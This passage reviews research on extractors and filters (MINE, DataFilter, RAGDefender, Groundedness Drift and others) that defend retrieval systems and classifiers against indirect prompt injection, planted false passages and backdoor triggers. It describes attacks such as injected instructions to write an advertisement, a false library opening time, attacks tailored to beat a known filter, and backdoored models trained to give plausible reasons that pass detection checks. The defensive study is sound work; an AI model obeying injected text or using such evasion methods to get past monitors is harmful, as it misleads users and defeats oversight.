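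Most designers add the extractor to save money or to keep irrelevant text away from the model. *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small encoder to estimate how much each sentence contributes to the answer. It matches the accuracy of the strongest other method tested and needs 3.7 times less memory. Like VIB's selector, it encodes the whole context before scoring any sentence, so an injected sentence could change the scores of genuine ones.

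*Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a single language model to extract sentences and then answer. The original passages probably remain in the model's context while it answers. If so, extraction filters nothing out, as in the classifiers that highlight a rationale but read the whole input.

### When the injected text is an instruction

An injected sentence can push a classifier towards the wrong label. A language model may also treat the sentence as an instruction and do a different task, such as writing an advertisement. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants text in a document the model will read instead of prompting the model directly.

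If the extractor is a language model, it may obey an injected instruction before the main model receives any text. In *CompressionAttack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe prompt-compression modules as a new attack surface, because their designers aim mainly to save tokens and often leave out safety training.

One remedy is to have the extractor output only sentence numbers and let an ordinary program copy those sentences verbatim from the source. A hijacked extractor then can't write an advertisement or invent evidence, but it can still choose the injected sentence or leave out the real evidence, and either choice can change the final answer.

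Checking an extractor's output against the source has the same weakness. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn written documents into access-control rules, which state who may do what. When its developers added 24 sentences meant to create false permissions, the extractor produced the false permission for 16 of them. A later stage compares each rule with the source text, but a rule correctly extracted from an injected sentence passes because the sentence is in the document.

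A stricter rule limits the kind of content that can pass. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), the model first specifies the data it expects from a tool, including the format and the allowed values. A language model then extracts only that data. If the expected data is a time of day, an advertisement doesn't fit the format, but a false time still does. An ordinary program should enforce the format, because the language model doing the extraction also reads the injected text.

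### Two attacks on the same passage

Suppose a user asks when the town library opens on weekdays. The retrieved passage states that the library opens at nine on weekdays, that the building dates from 1931, and that the reading room closes at six. An attacker adds the sentence "Since March, the library has opened at eleven on weekdays."

An extractor that selects relevant sentences will keep both the first sentence and the injected one, because both answer the question. The main model then receives two opening times and may well choose eleven, because "since March" suggests more recent information, even though neither stage has malfunctioned. This attack is harder to resist than the sentence about tea in a beer review. A careful reader can dismiss the tea sentence as irrelevant, but a person who had only this passage might also choose eleven. Catching the false sentence requires outside information,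 such as a second source or a record of who wrote each part.

The attacker might instead add an instruction to ignore the question and write a shoe advertisement. An extractor that only compares meanings will probably rank this instruction last, because it has nothing to do with opening hours. If the extractor drops it, the main model can't follow it.

An extractor that follows instructions may write the advertisement itself. Under the verbatim-copy rule, the program rejects that output, which leaves the main model with no evidence to answer from. An attacker could also instruct the extractor to select the injected sentence, which would pass the instruction on to the main model.

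An attacker who knows that the filter measures relevance can put the instruction inside a sentence that is otherwise about the library. A sentence-level extractor must keep or drop the whole sentence.

### Selecting by relevance

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested the relevance approach directly. MINE splits the retrieved text at sentence boundaries and merges short sentences into spans of at least 50 characters. An embedding model turns the question and each span into vectors of length one. MINE then looks for a set of spans $S$ that is close to the question and whose members are close to each other:

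$$\max_S\; -\tfrac12\log\!\big(1-\cos^2(e_q,e_S)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert e_i-e_S\rVert^2$$

Here $e_q$ is the question's vector, $e_i$ the vector of span $i$, and $e_S$ the average of the selected spans' vectors, rescaled to length one. The first term estimates the mutual information between the question and the selection, and grows with their similarity. The second term penalises spans that differ from the rest, with $\alpha$ set to 0.4.

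Suppose two genuine sentences each have a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.8 to each other. Selecting both gives a score of 0.35. Replacing one with an unrelated instruction that has a similarity of 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to the remaining sentence lowers the score to 0.09. But replacing it with a false sentence on the same subject that has the same similarities as the original leaves the score at 0.35, so MINE's formula gives no basis for choosing the true sentence.

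Phan and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that false passages planted to change an answer match the question's topic by design, whereas an injected instruction changes the task. All their tests use injected instructions, so the results don't show how MINE would handle the false opening time.

Trying every set of spans would take too long, so MINE gives each span a weight, adjusts the weights over 20 steps, and keeps the spans with the highest weights, five in short texts and 40 in long ones. The main model receives these spans, most relevant first, with an instruction to answer only from them.

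MINE keeps five spans, which can be most of a short text. At 20 words per span, a 140-word passage has seven, so MINE drops only two. This probably helps explain why accuracy on clean text with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, fell only from 92.5% to 92.2%.

With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, removing the penalty on outlying spans raised MINE's attack success rate from 0.5% to 12.0%. Phan and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on one of the benchmarks they report, which can overstate a method's performance, but the success rate stayed low for all larger values they tried.

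### Deleting what looks injected

Other filters search for the attack and try to keep everything else. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains a language model on contaminated texts paired with clean versions. The filter also reads the user's task, because some instructions belong in a text, such as a recipe's instruction to heat the oven. DataFilter generates the cleaned text, so a tester should check that every sentence in the output also occurs in the input. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) avoids this problem by labelling each token as injected or genuine and deleting the injected ones.

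To delete injected text, a filter must find where it starts and ends. One simple method searches for the shortest run of words that a detector flags, but *PromptLocate* (2025) explains that this is inaccurate. With the wrong boundaries, the filter can leave part of the attack in place or delete evidence along with it.

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) compares two ways of deleting injected instructions once a detector has flagged a document. One splits the document into segments and drops the suspicious ones. The other trains a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, to pick out the injected instruction. This second method removed at least 94.66% of instructions placed at the end of the document. For the two most difficult attack styles, it removed at most 67.77% of those placed at the start or in the middle. The attacks followed standard patterns and didn't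 target the filter.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, a filter for false passages. It estimates how many of the retrieved passages are malicious and then removes that many, based on how similar the passages are to each other.

Phan and colleagues ran both filters alongside MINE on questions from SQuAD. The short texts are passages from an existing benchmark, and the long ones are expanded versions that average 4,032 words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly, then the percentage of cases in which it followed the injected instruction. The fixed-attack columns average the results for five attack styles that are not tailored to the filter. In the last two columns, the attacker knows MINE's algorithm and all its settings, and hides instructions in on-topic text at both ends of the document.

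| Filter | Fixed attacks, short text | Fixed attacks, long text | Informed attacker, short text | Informed attacker, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 70.5 | 29.9 / 75.5 | 13.7 / 90.2 | 2.9 / 98.9 |
| RAGDefender | 37.4 / 52.3 | 23.4 / 81.0 | 29.1 / 40.8 | 30.3 / 56.9 |
| Detect and remove | 69.0 / 0 | 72.1 / 0 | 6.2 / 0 | 23.2 / 0 |
| MINE | 91.9 / 0.6 | 89.3 / 0.4 | 85.5 / 4.8 | 65.1 / 23.2 |

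The two figures in a cell can add up to more than 100 because a reply may answer the question and also follow the instruction.

MINE has the highest accuracy in every column. The detect-and-remove filter blocks every attack, but against the informed attacker it usually discards the answer too. An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a filter is useful unless accuracy is also high. RAGDefender does poorly, but its designers built it to handle false passages, not instructions.

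An attacker who knows about MINE succeeds much more often, especially on long texts, where the success rate rises from 0.4% to 23.2%. Phan and colleagues designed this attack to beat MINE, so it doesn't show how well the other filters would withstand attacks designed for them. It is also only one design, and a longer search might find a stronger attack on MINE.

The ranking changed when Phan and colleagues filtered the output of software tools used by an AI agent, after adapting MINE to structured data. With Llama-3.1-70B, the agent followed the injected instruction in 1.0% of its valid responses under RAGDefender and 2.1% under MINE. RAGDefender compares items with one another, which suits short structured records because an injected field stands out from the others. Both filters also cut the share of the agent's responses in a valid format from 98.8% to about 90%.

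The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. A newer model may follow injected instructions less often, with or without a filter.

### Filters for false passages

There is less evidence on false statements, which relevance alone can't exclude. In *Ranking Free RAG*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe the evidence a question calls for. Their system, METEORA, selects passages that match this description, and a second language model uses the same description to reject poisoned ones. They call these descriptions rationales, although the model writes them rather than extracting them.

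Across six datasets, METEORA cut the volume of evidence by 80%, raised answer accuracy by 33%, and made the system 4.4 times as robust to attack. The robustness figure is hard to use without the underlying rates, because it doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. It also doesn't show whether the attacker knew about the second model.

*RAGuard* (2026) removes each retrieved passage in turn and measures how much the answer changes. If one false passage caused the answer, removing it should change the answer. But if two false passages both give eleven o'clock as the opening time, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer may not change. The paper describes this weakness but includes no tests against several coordinated passages.

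### How much injected text the filters keep

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures what share of injected text one of these extractors keeps. Most studies report only whether the main model answered correctly and whether the attack succeeded. These results don't show whether an attack failed because the extractor removed the injected instruction or because the main model received it and ignored it.

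The closest measure is the removal rate for the small Qwen2 model, which is how often the injected instruction is absent from the cleaned document. For the two most difficult styles, at least 32% of instructions at the start or in the middle remained. The rate doesn't measure how much genuine text the filter also deleted.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) measures how often whole attacked documents get through the earlier retrieval step. On average, 79.9% stayed in the search engine's results and so reached the next stage, but for one type of attack only 59.3% did. The others dropped out because the added text made them a poorer match for the query, so ordinary retrieval filters out some attacks even though it isn't designed to.

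MINE's results give a minimum for its capture rate. The main model can follow an injected instruction only if it receives it, so under the informed attacker MINE must have passed one on in at least 4.8% of short texts and 23.2% of long ones. The true shares could be much higher if the main model often did not follow the instructions it received. Measuring them would only require recording which spans MINE kept.

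### Using quotations to expose a backdoor

Some language-model classifiers read the whole input and then quote part of it to justify their label. The quotation can't filter anything, but it may help to expose an attack such as a backdoor. The main check in Liu and Zou's backdoor study, Groundedness Drift, scores how far the model's one-sentence reason $r$ departs from the wording of the input $x$:

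$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x,r),\,G_{\text{tfidf}}(x,r)\}$$

$G_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input. $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ is the reason's highest similarity to any clause of the input, with rare words weighted more heavily. If three of a reason's four content words occur in the review, $G_{\text{lex}}$ is 0.75, and $D$ is at most 0.25. Each predicted label has its own threshold, so the check compares a reason for "positive" only with normal reasons for "positive".

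Before the check, the triggers produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. On film reviews, question types and toxic comments, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs both received that label and passed the check. On news articles, the share was between 1% and 10%, except for one combination of model and trigger, where it was 50.3%. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

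Liu and Zou then simulated an attacker who also trains the model to give reasons that fit the input. In tests on news articles with 10% false alarms allowed, between 69% and 92% of the triggered inputs now passed with the attacker's label. A more elaborate check, which also requires quotations and reruns the model on parts of the input, lowered this to between 46% and 63%. When 20% false alarms were allowed, between 43% and 51% still passed. This check can need up to 12 model calls per input.

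The prompt for this second check requires two exact quotations. Depending on the backdoor, the model gave at least one that occurred in the input for 72% to 81% of clean articles and 52% to 62% of triggered ones. A program is therefore still needed to check the quotations. The lack of a real quotation isn't a reliable sign of a trigger either, because using it as one would flag at least 19% of clean articles and miss more than half of the triggered ones.

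Even a genuine quotation may mislead. Liu and Zou set a threshold from clean examples, and 50% to 68% of triggered articles with a valid quotation still passed it with the attacker's label. The quotation can also come from text the attacker added. Groundedness Drift has the same weakness, and would give a perfect score to "The tea looks horrible" as the reason for labelling an attacked beer review negative.

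Requiring citations may still help as part of a larger defence. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) cites an experiment by Guo and Wei that combined cleaning the retrieved text, standardising its characters, and requiring a citation for every sentence of the answer. Together these measures cut attack success from about a quarter of queries to under 5%, but the combined figure doesn't show how much the citations contributed.

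### Selecting text or rewriting it

Some systems rewrite the input instead of selecting from it. For example, *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a prompt whose second step is called extraction but has the model combine useful information into a "coherent narrative". Rewritten text is harder to check than copied text because the model may have added something false, and the reader has to compare meanings instead of finding the sentence in the source.

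*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defends a classifier by rewriting its input. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model trained to reason step by step, checks the input for suspicious characters, words, sentence structures and meanings, then writes a corrected text and explains the changes. GPT-3.5-turbo classifies the corrected text.

The attacks came from an existing method that does not account for the defence. On three short-text tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 37.3% to 24.2% for one version of the attack and from 42.9% to 24.3% for a stronger one. On long film reviews, it fell from 38.7% to 30.1%. The improvement is moderate, and the two versions still succeeded 41% and 49% of the time on short film reviews.

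Unlike a selector, ExplainableGuard can restore a word that an attacker has changed, such as "goal" misspelled as "gaol". But repair involves guessing what the author meant. In one example from the paper, a film review describes a touching story, complains about the ending and concludes "I hate the movie." ExplainableGuard changes "hate" to "love" because the word contradicts the rest of the review. That was the right correction for an attacked review, but a real reviewer could have written the same sentence and meant it. The defence would then have reversed the opinion the classifier was supposed to detect.

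ExplainableGuard's explanations can make claims that the input doesn't support. When it corrects "gurl" to "girl" in a news sentence, it says the misspelling was probably meant to get past child-safety filters, but nothing in the sentence suggests that motive. Still, for 72.5% of 40 examples, at least one of two annotators would have trusted the defence on similar inputs, compared with 42.5% for a version without step-by-step reasoning. All 40 were successful defences, so the ratings don't show whether people would notice a bad correction.

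Earlier work had found that training a model to explain itself doesn't necessarily make it robust. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022) trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to answer common-sense questions, writing free-text reasons along with their answers. They tested the models on examples where relying on a misleading pattern from the training data would give the wrong answer.

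Learning to write reasons made some models more robust on some tasks when training data was scarce, but with more data it tended to make them rely more on the misleading patterns. The effect also depended on what the reasons contained. None of these tests used injected text, and the models had only 140 to 774 million parameters. The larger ones tended to benefit more from writing reasons, so the harmful effect may not carry over to today's much larger models.
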